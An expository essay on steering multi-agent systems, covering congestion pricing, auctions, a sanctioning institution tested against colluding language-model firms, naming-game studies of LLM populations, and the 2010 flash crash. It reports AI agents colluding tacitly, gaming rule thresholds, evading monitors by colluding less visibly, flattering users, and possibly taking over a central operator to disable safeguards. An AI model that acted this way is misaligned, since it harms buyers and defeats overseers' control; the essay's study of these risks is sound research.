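In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network, however large or complicated, where the delay on every link is a linear function of its traffic (*ax* + *b*). This means that when drivers choose their routes selfishly, their total delay is at most a third higher than under perfect central control. An operator may reasonably decide that intervening is not worth the trouble.

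The limit no longer holds if delays rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose the short road takes *x*<sup>10</sup> hours, so that it is fast until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it and travel for an hour. If 21% of them took the long road instead, the rest would arrive in under six minutes and the average trip would take 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

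More capacity can sometimes replace control. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that selfishly routed traffic never has a greater total travel time than twice as much traffic routed perfectly. Roughgarden derives a practical rule from this for links with a common type of queue. If the capacity of every link is doubled, selfish routing does at least as well as perfect routing did on the old network.

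Adding a link to a network can slow everyone down, however, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. Suppose two routes lead to a town. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes one hour. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and second on the other. Drivers divide evenly, so every journey takes an hour and a half. The city then builds an instant connection between the midpoints, which lets drivers use both narrow stretches. They all do, and every journey takes two hours. Closing the connection would save each driver half an hour, so a prohibition can benefit everyone without charging anyone.

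The 4/3 bound assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic and knows the delays exactly. Roughgarden and Tardos call both assumptions unrealistic. In a market where a few companies own most of the agents, the loss can be larger. Roughgarden describes a network with linear delays and four equally large users, each of whom can send traffic directly or by a detour. If all go directly, the total delay is 4. If all take detours, it is 10, yet no user can gain by changing route alone. Both patterns are equilibria, so an operator would only need to move the users to the better one once, without a permanent toll.

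### Rules for agents with private preferences

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules of a game. The designer decides what the agents may do and what they pay or receive, so that agents pursuing their own interests produce the outcome. This is the inverse problem again, but the designer chooses the agents' incentives instead of their programs.

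The designer usually does not know what the agents want, and the agents may lie about it. Suppose three agents want the same hour on a fast computer, which is worth €10 to the first, €7 to the second and €4 to the third. If the operator asked them how much the hour was worth, each would exaggerate. If the operator held an auction and the highest bidder paid its own bid, each would bid less than the hour was worth to it and try to guess the others' bids.

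In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the first agent wins and pays €7. Bidding €8 would not lower this price, and with a bid of €6 it would lose an hour it could have had at a profit. The second agent could win by bidding €11, but would then pay €10 for an hour worth €7 to it. Each agent therefore does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid. As with the toll, the winner pays what its presence costs the others, here the €7 that the hour would have been worth to the second agent.

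Honest bidding is the best choice even for an agent that knows nothing about its rivals, so the designer avoids the earlier problem that learning agents may never reach a Nash equilibrium. But the argument assumes that each agent knows what the hour is worth to its owner, acts on that knowledge, and bids independently. Software agents do not always meet these conditions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that AI agents invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, and fall for text adversaries write to mislead them. Agents trained to imitate human decisions may also copy human biases.

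### Agreements without a common authority

An auction needs somebody to run it, and in many open systems nobody has authority over all the participants. In *Computing as Interaction*, which draws on the 2005 roadmap, Luck and McBurney considered applications that span several organisations and have no single point of oversight. Only some participants are trusted, and developers have to treat many components as black boxes that they can neither inspect nor control. Luck and McBurney propose a group of methods called agreement technologies, which include negotiation, contracts, norms and ways of judging trust.

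Under this approach, participants check whether an agent keeps its public commitments, not how it works inside. A storage program's commitment, for example, might be to answer every request within a second. Its customers can time the answers without seeing its code, and a contract can set a penalty for late ones. Timing the answers is much easier than proving in advance that the program will always be on time, which Edmonds and Bryson showed to be impossible in general. But customers discover a failure only after it has happened.

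A penalty deters a breach only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the breach. If an agent gains €100 by breaking a contract and others detect one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed €400.

Reputation deters cheating because cheaters lose future business. An agent that expects to earn €10 from each of 20 further jobs will not cheat for €60 if it would then lose all of those jobs. But if it can return under a new name for €5, it gains by cheating. Luck and McBurney considered trust an open problem because existing software could confirm who a participant was, but could not establish and monitor trust in a system whose membership kept changing. They also thought automated auction design was probably several decades away.

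Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. In Burgess's Promise Theory, one agent influences another only when it offers something and the other accepts. Burgess considers impositions, which the receiver has not agreed to, generally ineffective. The Stockholm charge is consistent with this theory, even though individual drivers never agreed to the charge, because it applies at a boundary that the city controls. The city offers entry at a price, and drivers accept the price or stay away. Operators of open systems have similar power over agents that need something only they can provide.

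### An institution for software agents

An electronic institution puts rules and agreements into software that mediates between the agents. It defines the roles agents can take, the messages each role may send at each stage, and the consequences of breaking a norm (a rule of conduct). None of this requires knowing how the agents make decisions.

An institution can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation, or punish them, which is called enforcement. Auction software, for example, can refuse a bid that exceeds the bidder's credit. It cannot block a secret deal between two bidders, because they make the deal outside the software, so the institution has to look for evidence and impose a sanction. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe monitoring as a persistent bottleneck in this field. They built and tested an institution that detects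 and punishes collusion between language-model agents.

In their simulated markets, two firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to sell, and each product's price depended on the total quantity sold, which economists call Cournot competition. The firms can increase their profits by dividing the market between them. Suppose there are two products that cost nothing to make, and each sells at a price of 12 minus the total quantity of that product. If the firms compete in both, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If each firm takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Buyers then get 12 units instead of 16 and pay 50% more for each. Earlier research had found that firms run by language models divide markets this way without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

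The institution consisted of a public document and two programs. The document, called a governance graph, listed the states a firm could be in, the permitted moves between them, the sanctions, and the ways back to good standing. One program, the Oracle, turned public market results into cases backed by evidence. The other, the Controller, applied only the sanctions in the document and recorded its actions in a log that it could add to but not alter. Neither program changed the quantities the firms chose.

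Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six pairings of language models, with 90 runs under each condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without governance and in 5.6% (five runs) with the institution. Giving the firms only a written prohibition on collusion brought no reliable improvement.

This is good evidence that sanctions can restrain language-model agents when instructions alone do not. But the conditions favoured the institution. Each market had only two firms, and a single operator could see all the results. The researchers judged collusion from market structure, and the Oracle's evidence also came from market results, so firms that colluded less visibly might have escaped both the sanctions and the measurement.

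### Proposed markets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers a future in which AI agents trade with one another too fast for people to supervise. Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, call such a market a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless somebody acts. They argue for designing one deliberately, possibly with its own currency, so that a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread to the human economy.

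They also propose auctions that would compensate for inequality between users. Following an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, every user's agent would get the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Dworkin considers the result fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One pays 70 for a fast machine and keeps 30, while the other pays 20 for a slow one and keeps 80. If neither would swap, the division is fair by this test.

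Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more effectively, so equal budgets may not be enough. They also suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, since an owner could otherwise collect several budgets by inventing users. For oversight, they propose that automated monitors watch all trading, other software freeze suspicious transactions and collect evidence, and human experts decide only the most difficult cases.

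*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second proposal from much of the same team, considers the possibility that many limited agents could together perform any task that people can, although no single agent could. The team proposes several layers of protection because they do not expect any one measure to be sufficient.

One of these measures applies Pigou's toll to a database that many agents share. An agent that adds text repeating existing entries makes searches less accurate and more expensive for the others, so it would pay a fee that rises with the similarity between its text and those entries. A fee based on similarity alone would reward agents for inventing facts, because invented facts are new. The proposal therefore gives the low fee only to information that others can verify. Tomašev and colleagues add that repetition is sometimes useful, and that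 each application would need its own way of estimating what information is worth.

They also propose that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-risk tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, which would make it harder to escape a bad reputation by changing names. A small charge on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. Automatic halts would interrupt dangerous activity.

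The evidence for these plans is much weaker than for the older methods. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice", and *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for pilot projects, such as managing the electricity supply of a university campus.

| Method | Support so far | Not covered by that support |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls | A proof for many small agents; the Stockholm charge | A few large owners of AI agents |
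| Second-price auctions | A proof for independent bidders who know what they want | Bidders that collude or misjudge their owners' wishes |
| Monitoring and sanctions | Simulated markets with two language-model firms | Markets with many firms and several operators |
| Deposits, permanent identities and layered oversight for AI agents | Arguments and comparisons with human institutions | Whether they work in an agent market |

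### How agents can defeat the rules

Collusion undermines auctions as well as product markets. In the auction for computer time, the agent that values the hour at €7 could agree to bid nothing. The winner would then pay €4 instead of €7, and the two could share the saving.

Agents may not need an agreement to collude. Both Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues and *Distributional AGI Safety* cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A regulator would find no messages between these programs, and if it looked only at high prices, it might punish firms that had done nothing wrong. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some apparent collusion happens because programs explore too few alternatives. In certain Cournot markets, learning programs reach the competitive result on their own.

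Agents can also learn exactly where a rule begins to apply. Under a limit of 100 trades a minute, an agent can make 99, and an owner with ten agents can make 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, as auditors do. The governance graph is public, which lets owners foresee sanctions and check that the operator follows its own rules. An institution could combine the two approaches by publishing what it forbids and the penalties, but not its exact tests for violations. Even then, an owner could use cheap agents to find out which behaviour goes unpunished, so the institution would have to keep revising its tests.

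The lack of a central authority makes all these problems harder. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that everyone's choices together determine how permeable an agent economy is, so no single actor can change it. Suppose one market requires safety checks that add 5% to an agent's costs. If customers cannot tell which agents are safe, agents from a market without such checks will undercut the others. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes safety certificates that customers would pay more for. This may work when an unsafe agent would harm the customers themselves, but they have little reason to pay when it would harm other people, and in that case a law would have to require the certificate. A powerful central operator could also require it, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who took control of that operator, including a group of agents, could disable the safeguards or use them as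 a weapon.

An institution also can't punish agents as severely if they are free to leave. Unless a court can reach the owner, the most the institution can do is keep an agent's deposit and bar the agent from the market. If the deposit is €100 and future access to the market is worth €200 to the agent, the largest possible penalty is €300. Deterring the breach of contract described earlier takes more than €400. A larger deposit would help, but might exclude honest agents with little money. If the institution detected half of all breaches instead of a quarter, it would only need a penalty just above €200, which it could impose.

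## Can populations of language-model agents be steered?

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation in words to a large language model and acts on the reply. The two firms in each simulated Cournot market were such agents. Their decision rule comes from training, so an operator cannot simply look it up and change one number, as the designer of the two servers could. But these agents are unusually good subjects for complexity science, because an operator can put the same agent in the same situation ten thousand times and count what it does, which nobody can do with a cockroach or a commuter.

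### The naming game

Much of the research uses the naming game, which the human groups with the pictured faces also played. Agents meet in random pairs, and both gain if they propose the same name. They have no incentive to agree with anyone except their current partner.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. The agents picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in a new random order each time. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent received a record of its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

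Groups of agents reached agreement without a leader on all four models tested. Those running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by about the 15th round, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. A group of 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

### A bias that no single agent shows

Some letters won far more often than others, although each would have won equally often if they were interchangeable. Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

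The bias appears once agents have something to remember, so testing one agent with an empty memory would miss it. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. After two mismatches in a row, in which it played M against Q and then Q against M, it goes back to M 85% of the time. When the letters are swapped, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would go back to either letter equally often. More agents therefore play M, which makes M more likely to match, and its lead grows.

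The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. If the two letters were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twelve.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. They use "strong convention" for the letter that tends to win and "weak convention" for the other.

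| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In the human experiment, the critical mass was about 25%. In the language-model groups, it ranged from zero to two-thirds, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. Claude's threshold was the same whichever letter the group started with, as one would expect if it had little or no bias.

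The exact thresholds are uncertain. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had shorter memories and played in larger groups. Still, the differences between models in the table are too large to come from the small number of runs alone. A later study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), uses 200 runs for each minority size and defines the threshold as the smallest share that converts the group at least half the time.

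An operator who wants to change or protect a convention should therefore measure the threshold for the particular model and pair of options. An outsider who gained control of a few agents might be able to overturn a weak convention.

### What changes with the size of the group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies populations far too large to run with a real language model. It uses four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, many of which, such as "her" and "his", come from research on social bias.

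With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, including the incomplete ones at the start. Flint and colleagues tabulated the probability that the model would produce each word given each memory. They could then use the table to simulate any number of agents without querying the model again. In a check on 64 memories, the table differed significantly from the model's answers in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three. The simulated groups also closely matched groups of real language-model agents in the three cases that Flint and colleagues compared.

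In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Agents that slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that agreed on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- It created new ones. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Llama agents individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but their groups favoured "gay".

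The direction also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly identical tendencies across the four models, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". The reversal in the Llama groups appeared only with six or more agents, so a test with four would have led to the wrong prediction.

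A simple model shows why size matters so much. Suppose agents remember only their last encounter. After a match they repeat their word, and after a mismatch they choose word A with probability *a*. If a group of *N* agents starts evenly split, the probability that it ends up agreeing on A is

*a*<sup>*N*</sup> / [*a*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *a*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

| Agents | *a* = 0.55 | *a* = 0.51 | *a* = 0.501 |
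|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 24 | 99% | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Chance largely determines which word gets ahead in a small group, but in a large one its effects mostly cancel out, leaving any tendency that all the agents share. A 50.1% preference for one word would take about a million trials to detect reliably in a single agent, yet it determines the outcome in a population of 10,000.

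### The equation for the population

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues derived a mean-field equation. Let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. Then

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*),

where *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term describes agents leaving state *k*, because each encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The second adds up all the encounters that put an agent into state *k*. The researchers calculated every *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) from the table of measured probabilities, so they had nothing left to adjust to make the equation fit.

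In the simple model with a memory of one encounter, the equation reduces to

d*x*/d*t* = (2*a* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*),

where *x* is the share of agents saying A. If *a* is above one half, *x* rises to 1 from any starting point above zero. Agreement on B is then unstable, since a few agents saying A are enough to end it.

The full equation allows more possibilities. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, and the strong word won because populations starting with empty memories moved into its basin of attraction. An operator who wanted the other word could, in principle, push such a population across the boundary between the basins and then stop. For most pairs with Llama, agreement on one of the words was unstable, so an operator who wanted that word would have to keep pushing, as with smooth flow in dense traffic. For "less" and "more" in large Llama populations,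 agreement on either word was unstable, and the simulated agents went on using both.

This is a success for complexity science, because in 2005 designers lacked theories for predicting global behaviour from local behaviour. Flint and colleagues measured the local behaviour of agents whose rules nobody had written down, then used the equation to calculate what a large population of them would do. The predictions matched their large simulations, including the cases where no agreement formed.

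The result covers only populations of identical agents that meet at random and choose between two words. With ten words, the number of possible memories rises from 1,365 to about ten billion, so nobody could build the table in the same way. The agents also had to answer before explaining, which let the researchers read the probabilities directly. An agent that reasons at length before answering might behave differently. The equation also solves only the forward problem, not the inverse one.

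### Mixed populations

An open system will contain agents built on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models from seven families. The stronger model's convention took over, and within a family, models ranked in the same order by strength and by influence. The study's explanation is that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently, so the other models gradually adopt their word.

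If that explanation is right, whoever brings the strongest model into a population may steer it without intending to. It also suggests that groups of today's models would form conventions that are harder to dislodge than those in the earlier experiments, which used models from 2024 and early 2025. The study leaves open whether a test outside the population could identify the dominant model in advance. Without such a test, an operator has to run the mixture to see which model dominates.

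A stronger model's conventions may not always spread to other models. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) finds that some combinations of model families do not adopt one another's conventions, however often they interact. The outcome also depends on which agents the operator pairs. When agents met only similar agents, separate conventions could form and persist. Pairing agents from groups that disagreed could help the groups agree, if the agents remembered what their partners had said.

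The same study cautions against relying on a single measurement of the order parameter, because a population that has reached agreement can lose it again. Agents may also all say the same word while the probabilities behind their choices still differ, so the share of agents using a convention can overstate how secure it is.

### Choosing who observes whom

An operator that cannot change the agents or their rewards may still control what the agents see. A marketplace, for example, can publish every trade or only the day's average price. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested how much this kind of control can achieve.

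In each of 1,080 runs, ten identical agents played 20 rounds of one of six games. By default, each agent saw its own past actions and a short anonymous report on the group's last result. After the first round, the operator could add any of the 90 possible links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. The agents could not send messages.

| Game | What each agent decides | Private and common interests | Effect of more observation |
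|---|---|---|---|
| Sum guessing | A number, so that the group's total hits a hidden target | Agree | Helped |
| Discovery | Whether to try an unknown option that could benefit everyone | Broadly agree | Helped |
| Stag hunt | Whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if all ten join | Broadly agree | No clear effect |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared fund | Conflict | Hurt |
| Public goods with a threshold | The same, but the fund pays out only above a minimum | Partly conflict | Hurt overall |
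| Crowded bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full | Conflict | Hurt |

In the public goods game, an agent that contributes one unit gets half a unit back, while the group as a whole gets five. The group did best when agents could not see one another's contributions. When they could, they mostly copied the low ones.

Ilami and Heydari explain all six results by imitation. Seeing more of what others do makes an agent's choices depend more on theirs, so whatever behaviour is already common spreads, whether it is good or bad for the group. The agents' recorded decisions support the first step of this explanation. In five games, agents moved towards the past actions of those they observed, and in the crowded bar game they moved away from them.

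Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. The arrangement made little difference where interests broadly agreed. In the other three games, the worst arrangement was a "barbell", in which a narrow bridge joins two tightly linked groups. It lowered the group's welfare by 13% to 33% compared with the best arrangement. This doesn't follow easily from the imitation account, because behaviour spreads slowly across a barbell, and slow spreading should protect a group from bad habits. The researchers suggest that each half settled quickly into its own bad habit and saw too little of the other half to correct it. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

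The most important limitation is that every agent ran on the same small model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The result depends on what the agents tend to copy. If another model's agents contributed generously at first, generosity might spread in the same public goods game, and observation would then help. The sample of six games is also small. There are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation between helpful and harmful cases would occur by chance one time in 20. Ilami and Heydari describe their finding as a regularity within one population, not a general law.

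An operator can still use the method, if not the specific results. Before making its agents more visible to one another, it can run a small trial with them to see which behaviour spreads.

### Measuring coordination

An operator can also change the agents' instructions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied whether this turns a collection of agents into a coordinated group, and how to detect that coordination.

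Riedl's agents also played a guessing game. Each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. They learned only whether the sum was too high or too low, and did not know how many others were playing. If ten agents always guess the same number, their sum is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 254. They also tend to overshoot together, like the programs that all switched servers at once. To succeed, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

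Riedl tested for this kind of coordination by measuring synergy, the information that several agents' choices provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp is lit only when exactly one of two switches is up. You need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the lamp is lit, and one alone doesn't help, so all the information is synergy. Riedl applied the same idea to pairs of agents, measuring how much their current guesses, taken together, reveal about what they will both do next.

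The main experiment used 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules, a third also received a persona for each agent, with an occupation and personality, and a third received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In this last condition, agents took on more distinct roles, and their guesses revealed more about how the group's error would change. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups hit the target.

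The instruction therefore changed how the groups coordinated but did not measurably improve their results. Riedl did find that success was correlated with having both more synergy and more overlap in what members' choices revealed, though neither alone predicted success. A separate estimate of whether the instruction improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance.

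The evidence for synergy also depends on pooling the groups. On one of Riedl's two main tests, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. An operator could not use this test to decide whether a particular group was coordinated.

Riedl's preliminary trials, with 7,150 groups of three to 15 agents, are more immediately useful. Each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the models' temperature from 0 to 1, which makes their answers more random, increased the odds by about half. Randomness helps here for the same reason as it did with the two servers.

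In tests with other models, the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. Some agents running Qwen3, which reasons before it answers, got stuck deliberating about what the group would do. More reasoning therefore does not guarantee better coordination.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes this kind of measurement as a general standard, under which a group's behaviour counts as emergent only if it contains synergy. This would make claims about emergence testable. But operators should also measure the result they want, because Riedl's experiment shows that a group can become more coordinated without becoming more successful.

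### Language models as drivers

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put language-model agents in control of 22 simulated cars on a 230-metre ring road. The setup copied a 2008 experiment in which human drivers produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle. Every half second, the model GLM-4-Flash read each car's speed and the gap ahead, then chose a change of speed. A conventional program intervened to prevent collisions.

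When language models drove all 22 cars, waves formed and the average speed was 5.4 metres per second. When a standard car-following program drove them, traffic flowed smoothly at 7.8. Qi and Guan then mixed the two kinds of driver:

| Cars driven by the language model | Runs that ended in congestion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 6 of 11 |
| 6 | 10 of 10 |

About a quarter of the cars was therefore enough to congest the traffic. With fewer cars on the ring, a larger share was needed, and at the lowest density no waves formed.

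Each agent's written explanation was sensible on its own. In one case, three neighbouring cars had similar speeds and gaps of just over five metres. Two agents decided to slow down slightly to match the car ahead, and the third to speed up slightly to reach its target. Qi and Guan found such contradictory decisions under similar conditions in about 18% of the decision cycles they examined. The small differences shrank the gaps between cars until the safety program braked hard, and the braking spread backwards as a wave.

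Qi and Guan also tried to produce the waves without language models, by adding random noise, delays and differences between drivers to conventional programs. None of these produced waves of comparable size. However, they added the noise to cars that a stabilising program was still driving, so the comparison does not separate the effect of inconsistent decisions from the effect of removing that program. They tested only one small model, and only in simulation. Making its answers less random, by lowering its temperature to 0.1, barely reduced the waves.

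The safety program protected each car individually and did nothing to keep the traffic moving. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the control literature, Du and Chan (2026) recommend instead that a fast conventional controller do the driving, while the language model only adjusts the controller's goals or limits every few seconds or minutes. Engineers can then treat a mistake by the model as a disturbance. If the controller changes a car's speed by at most 2 km/h for each 1 km/h of error in the model's instruction, an error of up to 5 km/h changes the car's speed by at most 10 km/h.

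This argument holds only if the model's errors stay below some limit, and a language model can occasionally be very wrong. Software could reject instructions outside a safe range, but the remaining errors could still add up across many cars. Du and Chan consider the lack of formal stability proofs the main open problem in their field.

### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. It gives researchers a large population that no experimenter set up. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months.

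Much of the agents' activity on Moltbook resembled that of people. A few posts received most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post attracted new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The clearest difference was in voting. A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, but did not find the cause.

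These regularities would help an operator forecast how much attention posts will get. But the statistics do not identify a mechanism, so they do not show which change to the site would make agents argue less or check their facts more.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. It followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This suggests that an operator could influence the population by changing how the site awards or displays votes. But the study was observational, and agents that receive many votes may differ from the rest in other ways. Giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts would be a better test.

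It is also unclear how far Moltbook's agents act on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having more than two million registered agents and no human users in the loop. However, De Marzo and colleagues report that only about 12% of the 1.5 million accounts registered when they collected their data had ever posted or commented. They also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not verify whether an agent was acting autonomously. If one person gives 88 agents similar instructions, an apparent norm among them may have come from that person rather than from the agents' interaction.

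### Trial and error

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that developers mostly build teams of language-model agents by "blind trial-and-error". Developers change the number of agents, their roles or how they communicate, and keep whatever raises the score. They have no agreed list of factors to test, and often cannot tell whether a team improved because its agents worked together or because it used more computing power.

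Their remedy for the second problem is a measure called collaboration gain,

Γ = Φ<sub>M</sub> / Φ<sub>S</sub>,

where Φ<sub>M</sub> is the team's performance and Φ<sub>S</sub> is the best performance of a single agent with the same budget. Suppose one agent answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a team of five answers 80%. The team looks better. But if the single agent may also make five attempts, and its errors are independent, the majority of its answers will be right 84% of the time. Γ is then about 0.95, so the team has wasted some of its budget.

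The criticism is fair for teams that carry out practical tasks, but it goes too far when applied to the whole field, because Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of large populations from measurements of single agents. It partly applies to Ilami and Heydari's work. They varied one factor at a time under controlled conditions and had a theory to test, but the theory did not predict that the barbell would do worst.

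In practice, Γ can also overstate how good a team is, because nobody can be sure of having found the best way to use a single agent. Good performance is only part of what matters to an operator. A team with a Γ well above 1 can still respond unpredictably when someone changes its instructions, adds a new model or gives its members more information about one another.

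## Why do deployed systems still lose control?

Stock exchanges, power grids and cloud computing services are multi-agent systems that people depend on every day. Their operators have years of experience and many automatic safeguards, yet all three kinds of system have broken down within minutes. Each of the three failures described here involved positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction, unlike a controller's corrective feedback.

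### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

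Traders could see beforehand that the market was fragile. Worries about European government debt had unsettled prices all day. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting for the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price further than usual.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same group had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

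High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally keep, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell 3% in those four minutes. They then began trading contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

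The selling program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. A small model shows the danger in this. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in total, because fast traders pass it on, and that all other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute. If *V* is this minute's volume, the next minute's is

*V*<sub>next</sub> = *B* + 0.09*mV*.

Volume settles at 1.1*B* when *m* = 1, at 1.8*B* when *m* = 5, and at 10*B* when *m* = 10. Above *m* = 11.1 it never settles, and the program sells faster and faster.

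*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop, but the loop cannot fully explain it. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising rapidly. It was following the same rule and selling more than twice as fast as before, but buyers had returned, so its sales did not push the price down.

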